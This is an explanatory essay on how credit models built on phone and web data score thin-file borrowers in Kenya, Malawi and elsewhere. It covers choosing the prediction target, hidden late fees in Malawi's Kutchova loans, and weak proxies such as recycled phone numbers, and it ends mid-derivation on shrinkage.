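# How credit models trained on digital footprints fail the populations they target

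## What digital-footprint credit models are and whom they are meant to serve

A digital-footprint credit model is a statistical rule that uses the records a person leaves when using a phone, app or website to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. These records, the digital footprint, include calls, text messages, mobile-money transfers and the type of device. Lenders use such models mostly for thin-file borrowers, who have little or no record at a credit bureau. Credit bureaus, called credit reference bureaus in Kenya, collect and sell records of loans and defaults. Software makes the lending decision, often within seconds, and the loan is usually small.

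Ordinary lenders refuse thin-file borrowers mainly because they cannot tell good risks from bad ones at a cost the loan would cover. According to Björkegren and Grissen's *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2017), few people in developing countries have a credit score, most have little collateral, and lenders have weak legal means of recovering their money. A bank can interview applicants, and a microfinance group can have members vouch for one another, but this costs about as much for a $5 loan as for a $5,000 one, and a 10% fee on the $5 loan brings in only 50 cents. Richer countries also have thin-file borrowers. PYMNTS's *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (2026) puts the number of US adults without enough recent credit history at roughly 25 million.

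Digital lenders offer these people quick, expensive loans. Consumer loans typically last 7 to 30 days, according to Carboni's *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit*, a report for the mobile operators' association GSMA. In Rwanda, the Mokash service lends existing customers up to $340 for 30 days at a 9% fee, and adds another 9% of the balance if they haven't paid by then. A seven-day loan at 7–10% costs about 365–520% a year, even without compounding, far more than the 80–100% Carboni gives. Fees are high partly because customers who repay have to cover the losses from those who don't. Carboni reports that providers commonly plan for 30–40% of loans to default, but doesn't say how overdue a loan must be to count.

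### One application from start to finish

*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes in unusual detail how such lenders work. Mwesigwa spent nine months of 2025 in Nairobi, observed four start-ups that build credit scores, and interviewed 30 people from those firms, banks, telecoms companies and policy bodies. The paper gives enough detail to follow an imaginary applicant, a vegetable seller who has never had a formal loan and installs a lending app.

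The app first asks for permission to read the seller's text messages. M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom launched in 2007, sends a message after every transaction, as do banks and other providers. The software uses these messages to reconstruct an approximate account statement. Lenders use the messages because Safaricom holds the original records and outsiders have little access to them. People with local knowledge then have to decide what the messages mean. One contractor labelled 50,000 of them for a Silicon Valley start-up and suggested adding "food" and "sports betting" to generic categories such as time and amount.

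Data scientists then turn the sorted messages into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour, such as money received last month, money received the month before, and the share spent on betting. They can produce hundreds of features, but the practitioners in Nairobi usually kept fewer than 20.

A model combines the features into a score. At one large bank the usual method is logistic regression, which gives each feature x a weight b, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of repayment p:

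p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The weights come from past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. A new lender has no past loans, so it starts from an "expert scorecard", a table of points that experienced credit officers assign by judgement. A consultant who worked on early Kenyan scores called this "expert guesswork".

If the seller's score is 0.78 and the lender's cut-off is 0.75, the app approves the loan. The cut-off depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on an unpaid one. The lender then sets a limit, which may be as low as 500 Kenyan shillings (about $4) for a new customer. A data scientist at one bank described combining the credit bureau's score, weighted at 85%, with an internal score, weighted at 15%, and then checking what the customer can afford. Someone who could afford 1,500 shillings might get 1,000. A scoring firm that Mwesigwa and colleagues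 call Moonshot, a pseudonym, stopped simply approving or refusing applicants and now varies the amount. Two applicants who appear to have the same means can get different limits if one of them has something worrying in the record.

If the seller repays, the lender can offer a larger loan next time, a practice known as the credit limit ladder. A seller who has not repaid by a date the lender sets is in default. The lender adds either outcome to the data it later uses to retrain the model. One large bank updates its models for existing customers every month, while Moonshot does so less regularly.

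The seller's first score was an application score, a prediction about someone the lender has never lent to. Later decisions can use a behavioural score, which draws on the borrower's past loans with the same lender. Prediction is much easier with that loan history, but thin-file borrowers always start with an application score.

### How lenders measure a score

Lenders judge a score largely by how well it ranks people. The standard measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Practitioners in Nairobi quote the Gini coefficient, which rescales the AUC to run from 0 to 1 (Gini = 2 × AUC − 1).

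Five invented borrowers are enough to show the calculation.

| Borrower | Predicted chance of repayment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | repaid |
| B | 0.85 | repaid |
| C | 0.70 | defaulted |
| D | 0.60 | repaid |
| E | 0.40 | defaulted |

Pairing each of the three repayers with each of the two defaulters gives six pairs. A and B each rank above both defaulters, which gives four correct pairs. D ranks above one defaulter, E, but below the other, C, which gives one more. Five correct pairs out of six give an AUC of 0.83 and a Gini of 0.67.

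A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that a good behavioural model has a Gini of 0.6 and a decent application model one of at least 0.3, "because the data is scanty". These are equivalent to AUCs of 0.80 and 0.65. With an application model at that minimum, a randomly chosen defaulter gets a better score than a randomly chosen repayer about one time in three.

Neither the AUC nor the Gini determines how many borrowers will default. Halving every probability in the table would leave the ranking, and hence the AUC, unchanged. A product lead at a Kenyan bank complained of scorecards with a Gini of 0.80–0.85 that still produced default rates of 15–30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues reply that such a Gini should correspond to default rates of 3–6%, but the default rate also depends on the share of applicants who would default and on where the lender sets the cut-off.

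### The case for the method

The main attraction of these models is that they can reach people without bank accounts. In the South American country that Björkegren and Grissen studied, only 34% of adults had a bank account, while 89% of households had a mobile phone. The phone company already holds the records, so scoring one more person costs almost nothing. Carboni argues that the models can also help women, who can apply without travelling, facing a loan officer's prejudice or harassment, or telling relatives. But Carboni concedes that the algorithms may shut out people with few or small transactions, including women and people in rural areas.

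Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Rise of FinTechs* that better information can widen or narrow access to credit. A lender might have two groups of applicants, one with a 5% chance of default and one with 15%. If its profit margin is 16%, it already lends to both groups, and a more accurate score can only lead it to drop some people. If the margin is 14%, it refuses the whole riskier group, and a more accurate score lets it lend to the safer members. Thin-file borrowers are mostly in the second situation, so if a lender currently turns them all away, better information can only widen their access.

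Berg and colleagues also ran the best-known test of whether footprints predict repayment. They studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture retailer between October 2015 and December 2016. The retailer ships goods first and gives the customer 14 days to pay, so each order works as a short loan. The researchers count an order as a default when three reminders fail and the retailer passes the claim to a collection agency, on average about three and a half months after the order. The default rate was 0.9% for customers with a bureau score and 2.5% for those without one.

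The footprint consists of ten items that any website can record:

- the type of device, its operating system and the e-mail provider;
- the route to the site (a paid advertisement, for example, or a price-comparison page), the hour of purchase and whether the customer blocks tracking;
- whether the e-mail address contains the customer's name, and whether it contains a number;
- whether the customer types a name or address in lower case, and whether the first attempt at the e-mail address has an error in it.

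Some of the differences in default rates are large. The rate was 2.14% for orders from mobile phones and 0.74% for orders from desktop computers. It was 5.09% for customers who mistyped their e-mail address and 0.88% for the others. The researchers combined the items in a logistic regression and compared the result with the bureau score, first on the orders used to fit the model and then on held-out orders.

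| Information used | Customers | AUC, fitted orders | AUC, held-back orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau score | 254,819 with a bureau score | 0.683 | 0.681 |
| Footprint | the same | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| Both | the same | 0.736 | 0.728 |
| Footprint | 15,580 without a bureau score | 0.722 | 0.684 |

The footprint's lead over the bureau score is too small to make much of, but the gain from using both is more solid. The two scores have a correlation of only about 10%, so each picks up risks that the other misses. The last row matters most for thin-file borrowers. Its held-out figure of 0.684 is more reliable than the fitted figure, which is almost four points higher, because the sample contains fewer than 400 defaults. The held-out figure is still about as good as the bureau score's result for people who have one.

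The retailer began using the footprint on 19 October 2015, with results that are harder to interpret. Among customers without a bureau score, the default rate fell from 11.65% in the six weeks before to 6.44% in the six weeks after, while the share of these customers allowed to buy on invoice stayed at about 10%. This looks like a gain for the lender and none for the excluded. Berg and colleagues respond that the firm regarded the earlier losses as unsustainable and would probably have stopped offering these customers credit altogether without the footprint. That is plausible, but it relies on the firm's own account. The retailer also switched every customer over on the same day, which leaves no comparison group, although there was no similar fall in the same weeks a year later.

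These customers are quite different from the vegetable seller in Nairobi. They were spending about €325 on furniture, and a first bureau had already confirmed that they existed and were not bankrupt. Berg and colleagues urge caution about applying the result to developing countries.

Björkegren and Grissen come closer, with data on 7,068 subscribers whom a South American telecoms company was moving from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which amounts to about $30 of credit a month. Default meant being more than 15 days overdue, and 11% defaulted. The company was deliberately permissive in choosing subscribers so that it could learn about the risks. The data are unusual because most lenders see repayment only from people they have already screened (the problem of selective labels). The researchers computed about 5,500 features from records of calls and texts, without their content, such as how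 regular a person's phone use was, whether it was growing, and how far they travelled.

No single feature had a correlation with default above 0.16, but the phone models, which combined the features, predicted default better. Among people with a bureau file, they reached AUCs of 0.61–0.76, compared with 0.51–0.57 for models built on bureau records. Among people with no file, about 15% of the sample, they reached 0.63–0.77. If the company had accepted only the safer half of customers with files, based on bureau records, 9.7% would have defaulted. Choosing that half with the most conservative phone model would have lowered the rate to 8.3%, a useful but modest reduction of 14 defaults per thousand customers. The same model could identify a group without files that defaulted at a rate of only 6.6%.

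When Björkegren and Grissen trained on earlier customers and tested on later ones, the AUC of their best standard model fell from 0.76, the top of the range, to 0.60. More cautious models, which compared people only with others who joined in the same week, went from 0.62–0.63 to 0.59–0.64. The bureau models scored 0.55–0.58 on the same later customers, so the advantage remained but was much smaller than the headline figures suggest. In addition, the loan was a phone bill, and the company could cut off service to anyone who failed to pay. Grissen worked at the time for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a firm that develops this kind of score.

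### The products and how many people use them

By then lenders were already using the idea. M-Shwari, which Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched in Kenya in 2012, offered loans of 100 to 50,000 shillings (about $1 to $500) without collateral. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe its first scoring rule as a scorecard built on call records and airtime purchases, whereas Björkegren and Grissen mention a simple rule based on mobile-money use. Tala followed in 2014 and Branch in 2015. Both are Silicon Valley start-ups that lend through smartphone apps and use their own scoring models, so they can work outside the closed data systems of banks and telecoms companies.

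In the United States, the newest models draw more on bank accounts and credit files than on phone traces. *Plaid launches AI credit & fraud models for lenders* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other financial services, released a cash-flow score in October 2026 that it says predicts 42% better than traditional credit data alone. The instalment lender Affirm has also changed the type of model it uses. *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that since September Affirm has used a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, at its US checkouts. Older models mostly take in summary measures, such as total debt, while the transformer takes in the order and timing of events in a person's credit history. Affirm now approves some people whom its earlier models declined, including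 some with no FICO score, the standard US credit score. In January, Affirm (2026) announced that it was also adding account balances and cash-flow trends, with a fresh decision at each purchase. Its customers overlap only partly with thin-file borrowers, because many have low FICO scores rather than none. Affirm served about 23 million active consumers in its 2025 financial year, and 53% had scores below 660.

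Borrowing of this kind has become ordinary in Africa. Carboni, citing the World Bank's Global Findex survey, reports that 7% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa borrowed from a mobile-money provider in 2024. The share was 22% in Uganda and Ghana and about a third in Kenya. These figures may leave out loans from separate apps such as Tala and Branch. The room for growth attracts lenders, since 70% of adults in the region borrowed money that year but only 12% borrowed from a formal source.

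## Choosing what the model predicts

Before training a model to score a vegetable seller in Nairobi, a lender must define a good customer. This could be someone who repays, someone who makes the lender money, or someone who ends up better off for having borrowed. The same person can meet one definition and fail another. A seller who pays a month late has still repaid, may have earned the lender triple the usual fee, and may have gone without stock to make the payment.

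Most digital lenders predict repayment, which *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) describes as their normal practice. Repayment is a convenient target because the lender's software records it for every loan, usually within weeks.

The lender still has to choose a date by which the borrower must have paid. A model trained on repayment by a fixed date can't distinguish someone who pays just after it from someone who never pays, a point that *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes about Upstart, a US lending platform. A customer who pays three weeks late counts as a defaulter under the South American phone company's 15-day rule but as a repayer under the German furniture retailer's much later one. The model learns to avoid late payers if the date is early, and to treat them like everyone else who pays if the date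 is late. Which date suits the lender depends largely on what it charges for late payment.

### The break-even repayment probability

Suppose a lender hands over a principal L and charges a fee f, due together with the principal. If the borrower repays, the lender gains f. If not, assume that it loses the whole of L. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the expected profit is

p × f − (1 − p) × L

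*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) defines a "profit score" in the same way, with general amounts for the gain and the loss. The lender breaks even when the expression equals zero, which means that p × (L + f) = L. The break-even repayment probability is therefore

p* = L / (L + f)

The vegetable seller had a score of 0.78. The table shows what a lender could expect from a 1,000-shilling loan to that seller at three different fees.

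| Fee | Break-even repayment probability | Expected result on 1,000 shillings at p = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | −142 |
| 22.5% | 81.6% | −44.5 |
| 32.5% | 75.5% | +33.5 |

Higher fees make it profitable to approve riskier borrowers, which is a real argument for expensive credit. At a 10% fee, the lender needs more than nine in ten borrowers to repay, and a weak application score will identify few thin-file borrowers who are that safe. But at 32.5%, the lender can make money from a group in which nearly a quarter never repay, and the formula counts those people only as a cost.

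The formula leaves out several things. Lenders often recover part of an unpaid loan, so *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) multiplies the loss by a loss rate d. If the fee is a share r of the principal, the break-even probability is d / (d + r). At a 10% fee, a lender that recovers 20% of defaulted principal needs 89% of borrowers to repay, rather than 91%. The cost of funds and staff raises the break-even probability. A lender that expects repayers to come back for larger loans may also accept a loss on the first one.

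The formula also treats p as fixed, but Wang and colleagues note that charging someone more because a model rates them as risky can make them less likely to repay. If the 32.5% fee reduced the seller's chance of repaying from 0.78 to 0.74, the lender would be losing money again.

Late fees also make the lender's income depend on when people pay. Suppose the fee is 10% for paying on time and 32.5% for paying very late. One borrower has a 90% chance of paying on time and otherwise never pays. Another has an 80% chance of paying very late and otherwise never pays. On a loan of 1,000, the lender expects to lose 10 on the punctual borrower and gain 60 on the late one. A model trained on repayment would rank the punctual borrower higher, but training it on profit would reverse the order. Training on profit is an established technique, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026)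 cites studies from 2010 to 2025 that optimise credit models directly for profit.

### A "predicted profitability" score in Malawi

In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) were able to compare a lender's score, its fees and the repayment of its loans in Malawi. They studied Kutchova, a loan that FDH Bank funds and the phone company Airtel Malawi offers through its mobile-money service. Airtel relaunched the loan in July 2019 after a dormant period. A separate scoring firm gave a "predicted profitability" score to about 590,000 customers who had never taken a Kutchova loan. The firm required at least six months of mobile-money records and, as far as the researchers know, used no other data.

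The predictions ran from −0.91 to −0.01, and the firm converted them into scores between 374 and 912. Customers needed a score of 834 to qualify, equivalent to a prediction of −0.14, and about 44,000 new customers reached it. The bank had limited money to lend, so the cutoff was set to make about 50,000 customers eligible, including some 6,000 who had borrowed before. Break-even calculations played little part in the choice. Even 50,000 proved too many, and just under 27,000 customers got access in 2019. About two-thirds of those eligible had a limit of 1,000 kwacha, or roughly $1.40, enough for a kilogram of rice or a litre of diesel.

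The loan cost 10% and was due after 15 days, including a grace period. Airtel's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days overdue, but the company charged 12.5% as soon as the deadline passed, apparently by adding the ordinary 10% fee a second time. It charged another 10% after 15 more days. A borrower could therefore pay 10%, 22.5% or 32.5% in total, depending on when they repaid. The menu for requesting a loan didn't mention late fees, and borrowers first saw the 12.5% figure in a text message less than a day before the deadline. The researchers learned of it only when they analysed Airtel's loan records. Of the borrowers they surveyed, 29% knew the basic fee and 46% knew there was a late fee. Airtel treated a loan as in default 45 days after the due date.

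Borrowers repaid 38% of loans in full and on time, 47% in full but late, 4% only in part, and 11% not at all. Late payers returned an average of 126.6% of what they had borrowed, and partial payers returned 37.7%. If all loans were the same size, then of every 1,000 kwacha lent, 470 would have gone to late payers, who would have returned about 595, and 40 to partial payers, who would have returned about 15.

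| Outcome | Lent | Returned | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on time | 380 | 418 | +38 |
| Repaid late | 470 | 595 | +125 |
| Repaid in part | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| Never repaid | 110 | 0 | −110 |
| All loans | 1,000 | 1,028 | +28 |

If all the late payers had paid on time, they would have brought in 47 kwacha instead of 125, and the lender would have lost about 50 kwacha per 1,000. These figures are rough, partly because the shares are rounded. The researchers' own loan-by-loan average is a gain of about 47 kwacha, but subtracting the 78 kwacha of late fees still leaves a loss of about 31.

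The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion. Borrowers repaid 85% of loans in full, which is too few to break even with a 10% fee. Late fees raised the average fee on a repaid loan to about 19%, which lowers the break-even probability to 84%. These figures leave out the bank's costs and the transaction fees that Airtel earns, so the true profit is uncertain.

Brailovskaya and colleagues conclude that the most profitable customers are those who pay late, so the lender has an incentive to look for people who have the money but overlook the fees. Borrowers repaid about a fifth of overdue loans within a day of the deadline, which the researchers take to mean that the money was already in their accounts. Airtel's software tried to collect the money automatically, but only after the deadline, and charged the late fee when it did.

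A model could probably learn to find these customers. Among people with the 1,000-kwacha limit, those aged 18–24 paid about 37 kwacha more in late fees than those aged 25–59, against a sample average of 195 kwacha. Late fees also rose with years of schooling. The researchers infer that the people making these mistakes are not the poorest, and that the sums may be small enough for them to ignore. That makes the harm less serious, at least while the loans stay this small.

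There is little sign that the 2019 score was already doing this. The researchers suspect that "predicted profitability" was really a prediction of repayment, and they expect future versions to take late fees into account. Every prediction was negative, which fits their suspicion, since it would be strange for a lender to approve 44,000 people if it expected to lose money on each of them. If the figure was the chance of default with a minus sign in front, the cut-off of −0.14 meant a 14% risk, close to the 15% of loans that borrowers failed to repay in full. This is a guess, since the researchers had no access to the algorithm. The fee, which was five times the advertised one, is stronger evidence of bad conduct.

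An advertising campaign that July also showed how much repayment can depend on what the lender does. Customers normally took about 1,000 loans a week, but they took more than 2,000 on 23 July alone. Including fees, these borrowers' repayments as a share of principal were 10 percentage points lower than those for loans taken on nearby days, and the lender got back less than it had lent. All of them had already passed the same credit check. The advertisement either drew in people who were less able to repay or led people to borrow at a worse moment, and a score calculated months earlier could not account for either effect.

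### Measuring benefit

Training a model to predict benefit would require data on how each borrower fared with the loan and how the same borrower would have fared without it. The lender's records contain a repayment date for every past borrower, but nothing that could serve as a label for benefit, because the lender sees only one of the two outcomes.

*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* gives each person a welfare score alongside the profit score, with a weight that determines how much welfare counts. In the paper's lending example, however, the welfare scores come from a rule about how far acceptance rates may differ between groups, not from how anyone fared after borrowing. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary training already has a built-in welfare function, which values every correct prediction equally and nothing else. Under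 that function, correctly refusing someone who would default is as good as correctly approving someone who would repay, regardless of how the decision affects either person.

Researchers can estimate the average benefit of a loan for a group. One way is to give loans at random to some people the lender would normally refuse, as *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) did in Nigeria. Brailovskaya and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cut-off. People who scored 833 are almost identical to people who scored 834, but only the group with 834 could get a Kutchova loan. If the two groups' lives differ noticeably a few months later, access to the loan is the likely reason.

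The researchers looked at 10,768 customers with scores from 827 to 842 and had survey answers from 3,996 of them. About 34% of those who barely qualified for a loan took one within nine months, and on average eligible customers borrowed about $2. Access raised the share who were satisfied with their financial well-being by 12 percentage points, from 55%. It had no detectable effect on borrowing from other sources or on an index of financial security, which covered needs such as affording food and school fees. Almost nobody used the loans for an emergency, which is unsurprising because the typical emergency that needed money cost $26.

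The satisfaction result is encouraging but should be treated carefully. It was the only clear improvement among several outcomes. The simple difference between eligible and ineligible people in the same range of scores was five points, so the larger estimate depends on the researchers' trend lines and adjustments. It is also hard to see how a loan of $1.40 could change so many people's view of their finances. The evidence against serious harm is more convincing, since 90% of borrowers said they liked the product and only 12% had ever regretted a loan. These people were close to the cut-off, so they were among the riskiest customers the lender accepted, and access to the loans doesn't seem to have harmed them on average. Some may still have been harmed, and a lender can't tell from an average which applicants will be.

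Since so many borrowers didn't know the terms, better information might seem an easy way to bring the lender's interests and theirs closer together. The same team tested this with 26,467 newly eligible customers, whom they divided at random into four groups:

- one group received an automated phone lesson of about 15 minutes on the costs of borrowing, followed by text messages about the terms;
- one received only the text messages;
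- one received a three-minute call that mentioned Kutchova but taught nothing about borrowing;
- one received nothing.

The lesson followed a shopkeeper deciding how to pay for stock. It covered the 10% fee, the existence of late fees and the option of using savings instead. About half of that group took it.

Knowledge rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the lesson group. Over the next nine months, 42.5% of that group took a loan, compared with 40.6% of the group that received nothing, and the total borrowed was about 9% higher. By the end of that period, 21.3% of the lesson group were in default, compared with 19.7% of the group that received nothing. The text messages and the short call had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, reports that the lesson slightly improved repayment. But the share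 of loans repaid on time rose by only 1.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Default rose mainly because people took more loans and so had more chances to default.

About 65% of those who completed the lesson said it made the loan seem cheaper than they had thought. Perhaps they had overestimated the cost and were right to borrow more. But the lesson gave the advertised late fee of 2.5%, because the researchers didn't yet know the real one. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, since most people hadn't known there was a late fee. Still, the trial can't show what customers would have done if the lesson had given the true price.

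### The objection to optimising predictions

Wang and colleagues object to building any decision rule around the most accurate prediction. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then decide how to treat that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including Upstart's credit model and software for courts, employers and hospitals. Two of their seven objections concern the choice of target.

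The outcome a developer can measure often differs from the one it cares about. In healthcare, Optum predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of white patients with similar illnesses, and the model tended to overlook their needs. Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have solved this. In credit, Upstart says it predicts creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. It doesn't disclose the outcome its model actually predicts, but outside sources suggest it may be repayment or future salary.

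The other objection is that an accurate prediction doesn't determine what the lender should do. A model can estimate that someone has a 70% chance of repaying a loan due in 15 days, but changing the repayment schedule can change that chance. The lender could refuse the loan, charge more or allow more time, but a standard model trained on past loans doesn't compare the effects of these choices. The Kutchova advertising campaign is a small example of this problem.

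The remaining objections concern the data, the limits of prediction, unequal errors between groups, the difficulty of appealing, and people who change their behaviour to suit the model. Wang and colleagues argue that all seven objections arise from steps that every such system shares, so developers can't resolve them with a technical fix without giving up what makes the method attractive. They therefore want to treat each system as illegitimate unless its developers show that it is justified.

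I find the objections about targets stronger than the general presumption. ​

Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases for their importance, so the cases are a weak basis for conclusions about every system of this type. They rated their evidence of a mismatched target as only partial for Upstart. They also accept that the standard should be looser for private firms than for governments, for opportunities such as loans than for punishments, and when the stakes are low. These considerations all favour a lender offering $1.40 loans.

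The lack of alternatives is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues say that a decision-maker deserves more scrutiny when people have little choice, but also that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Both points apply in Malawi, where Kutchova was the only digital cash loan from a mobile operator until the end of 2020. Village savings groups charged about 21% over roughly two months, and moneylenders about 36%.

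A lender can also argue that predicting repayment serves borrowers. Someone who repays could presumably afford the loan, and a model that screens out likely defaulters spares them fees, debt collectors and a bad credit record. A lender that ignored repayment would soon run out of money to lend. This defence is reasonable, and it applies much better to repayment than to profit, since a model that predicts profit can favour people because they struggle to pay on time.

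A repaid loan doesn't always mean the borrower could afford it. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that some Kenyans pay off one digital loan by borrowing elsewhere, which looks like success in the first lender's records. A milder version of this problem is common in the Malawian data. In about 35% of all Kutchova loans, the borrower's mobile-money account didn't hold enough on the due date, but the borrower repaid in full later. Some of these borrowers may have had cash at home, but a model that counts every loan repaid before default as a success would treat these loans the same as the 38% repaid on time.

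A lender that wanted to account for affordability could train its model to count only on-time repayment as success, or check affordability separately, as the Nairobi bank does when it sets a limit. Either change would probably lead to smaller loans or fewer approvals. At Kutchova's prices, the lender would also give up some of the late fees that kept the lending from losing money.

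## Turning phone and web traces into predictors

A lender can't directly observe whether the vegetable seller in Nairobi will be able and willing to repay, so it predicts repayment from proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the ones it can't observe. Money received last month is a proxy for income, and the share spent on betting is a proxy for how carefully someone handles money.

The Nairobi ethnography by Mwesigwa and colleagues shows from the inside how people choose these proxies. Mwesigwa sat in on the start-ups' work sprints and attended 11 technology events, and 13 of the 30 interviewees worked in AI and data. Moonshot had 10 to 20 staff, and the other start-ups had fewer than ten each. One start-up supplied an anonymised dataset with over 80,000 rows and more than 260 columns. Access was partial because the teams mostly worked remotely and protected their methods with non-disclosure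 agreements. The study is therefore much better evidence of how practitioners reason and what goes wrong than of how common the failures are.

### From text messages to features

The chief executive of one start-up said the company would have built its system around e-mail in the United States, because shops there confirm purchases that way. In Kenya, a person's text messages contain the fullest record of their spending.

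For example, a message might state that the phone's owner received 2,000 shillings from a named sender at 6.14 p.m. and now has a balance of 3,150. A parser, software that extracts set items from text, records the direction of the payment, the amount, the other party, the time and the balance as one row in a table. A few hundred of these rows make a rough account statement.

The parser can find the 2,000 shillings, but the message may not show whether the money came from a sale, a relative or another lender. Moonshot had collected more than 500 million data points from users' phones, but one of its data scientists still spent four hours reading transactions by hand to work out how people earned, spent, saved and bet. A product lead at a bank admitted that the rebuilt statements are not fully accurate. They miss cash, so a seller who takes half of all payments in cash will appear to have half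 their actual sales.

Data scientists usually keep only 10 to 20 of the hundreds of possible features from this table, which they choose by checking how strongly each one correlates with repayment and with the others. If money received and money spent rise and fall together, the model gains little from having both. A Moonshot data scientist dismissed other companies' boasts of thousands of features as a "PR exercise". Limiting the number of features makes statistical sense, because if a team tests 300 useless features against past repayment and keeps every one that passes at the usual 5% level, about 15 will pass by luck.

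At one large bank, data scientists sort each remaining feature into ranges, called bins, before fitting a logistic regression. Each bin gets its own weight, so a rise in monthly income from 2,000 to 10,000 shillings can affect the prediction much more than the same rise from 200,000 to 208,000. The drawback is that the model treats everyone in the same bin as identical on that feature.

### Where the proxies break

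Lenders often treat a phone number as if it identified one person, but operators reassign numbers that fall out of use. Sakwa K (2026), in *Kenyan Court Blocks Telcos From Reassigning Phone Numbers Without Original Owner’s Consent*, reports that under Safaricom's terms a line expires after 120 days of inactivity, counted from the end of the last top-up's validity. A manager who had worked at a large telecoms company told Mwesigwa that most lenders use the number to find and verify borrowers, even though six or seven people may have held it and most of them may have taken digital loans. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that a new holder can end up with an earlier owner's debt and even their bad record at a credit reference bureau.

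This doesn't happen with every lender. HapaKenya's *M-Shwari loans are tied to your ID number* (2026) explains that M-Shwari debts and bureau listings follow the borrower's national ID, so the new holder of a phone number starts with a clean record. Business Radar reports that M-Shwari says the same. Some lenders may look up an applicant's history by ID and others by phone number, which would explain the difference, but there is no figure for how many use phone numbers.

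Even an ID check may not fully solve the problem. Sakwa K notes that the new holder of a number can receive M-Pesa transfers and bank passcodes meant for the previous one. A lending app that reads text messages could count these transactions as the applicant's own.

Kenya has begun to act on recycled numbers, mainly to protect privacy. The High Court ruled in March 2026 that operators must not reassign numbers without safeguards, including the previous owner's consent. New rules from the Communications Authority require operators to try for three months to reach the owner of an inactive number and, if they fail, to separate the owner's data from it, according to allAfrica's *Telcos Compelled to Notify Subscribers Before Recycling Mobile Numbers Under New Rules* (2026). The authority has also proposed a central database of recycled numbers, which *Kenya’s recycled SIM rules target privacy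 risks for banks and mobile money* (2026) describes as a check for firms that send messages to customers. Operators would submit their lists only every three months, so the database could miss a recent change. GSMA's *Manage phone number change of ownership* (2023) describes a more direct check, which lets a digital service find out whether a number's subscriber has changed since a given date. A lender could then ignore any record from before the change.

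Shared phones cause the opposite problem, with several people behind one device. Moonshot gives each phone an identifier and checks whether other people have used the phone to borrow. One of its data scientists described a phone with 20 applications in ten days from four different numbers as "weird". This may well be fraud, but a family of four sharing a handset, each with their own SIM card, would produce the same pattern if each of them applied to five lenders. The same data scientist said that some borrowers have loans from five or six lenders. Mwesigwa and colleagues note that phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poorer people in cities, the groups these lenders say they want to reach. They don't report how many honest applicants the check turns away.

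Analysts have also misjudged which behaviours predict repayment. Some teams assumed that savers are good risks and gamblers are bad ones, but several practitioners recalled cases where this didn't hold. The firms treat the details as trade secrets, so the reasons are mostly guesswork. One possible reason is that someone who saves through a neighbourhood savings group may show no savings on the phone. Income can mislead too, as Moonshot found when its first model, built on cash flow, failed.

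The evidence on betting is mixed. Practitioners said that the heaviest bettors do default more often, but so many young Kenyans bet that penalising all of them would exclude a large part of the market. Moonshot says it offsets the penalty with another, undisclosed feature. The Hustler Fund, a government scheme offering small digital loans since November 2022, ignored both betting and account turnover because existing scores excluded most of the population. The telecoms manager put the fund's repayment rate well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally, but didn't give the date by which borrowers had to pay. Dropping the betting feature may have lowered repayment, but so may the president's announcement that defaulters would not be listed with the credit bureaus, which removed a major reason to repay. These figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

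### What sparse data does to a good borrower

Even a sound proxy is of limited use when a lender has only a few observations. Two weeks of good sales could mean a healthy business or a lucky fortnight. A sensible lender will therefore place its estimate somewhere between the applicant's own record and the average for similar people:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The signal is the score based on the applicant's record alone. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the lender should trust that record. Statisticians call this weighting shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

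Suppose the group average is 80, the lender's cut-off is 90, and two applicants both have a signal of 95. One has a long record and the other a short one.

| Applicant | w | Calculation | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 0.8 | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 | 92 | approve |
| Short record | 0.3 | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 80 | 84.5 | refuse |

The second applicant may be as good a borrower as the first. If the maximum score is 100, nobody with a w of 0.3 can pass, because even a perfect signal gives an estimate of only 86.

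The value of w depends on how much people in the group really differ and how noisy the signal is:

w = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of the noise)

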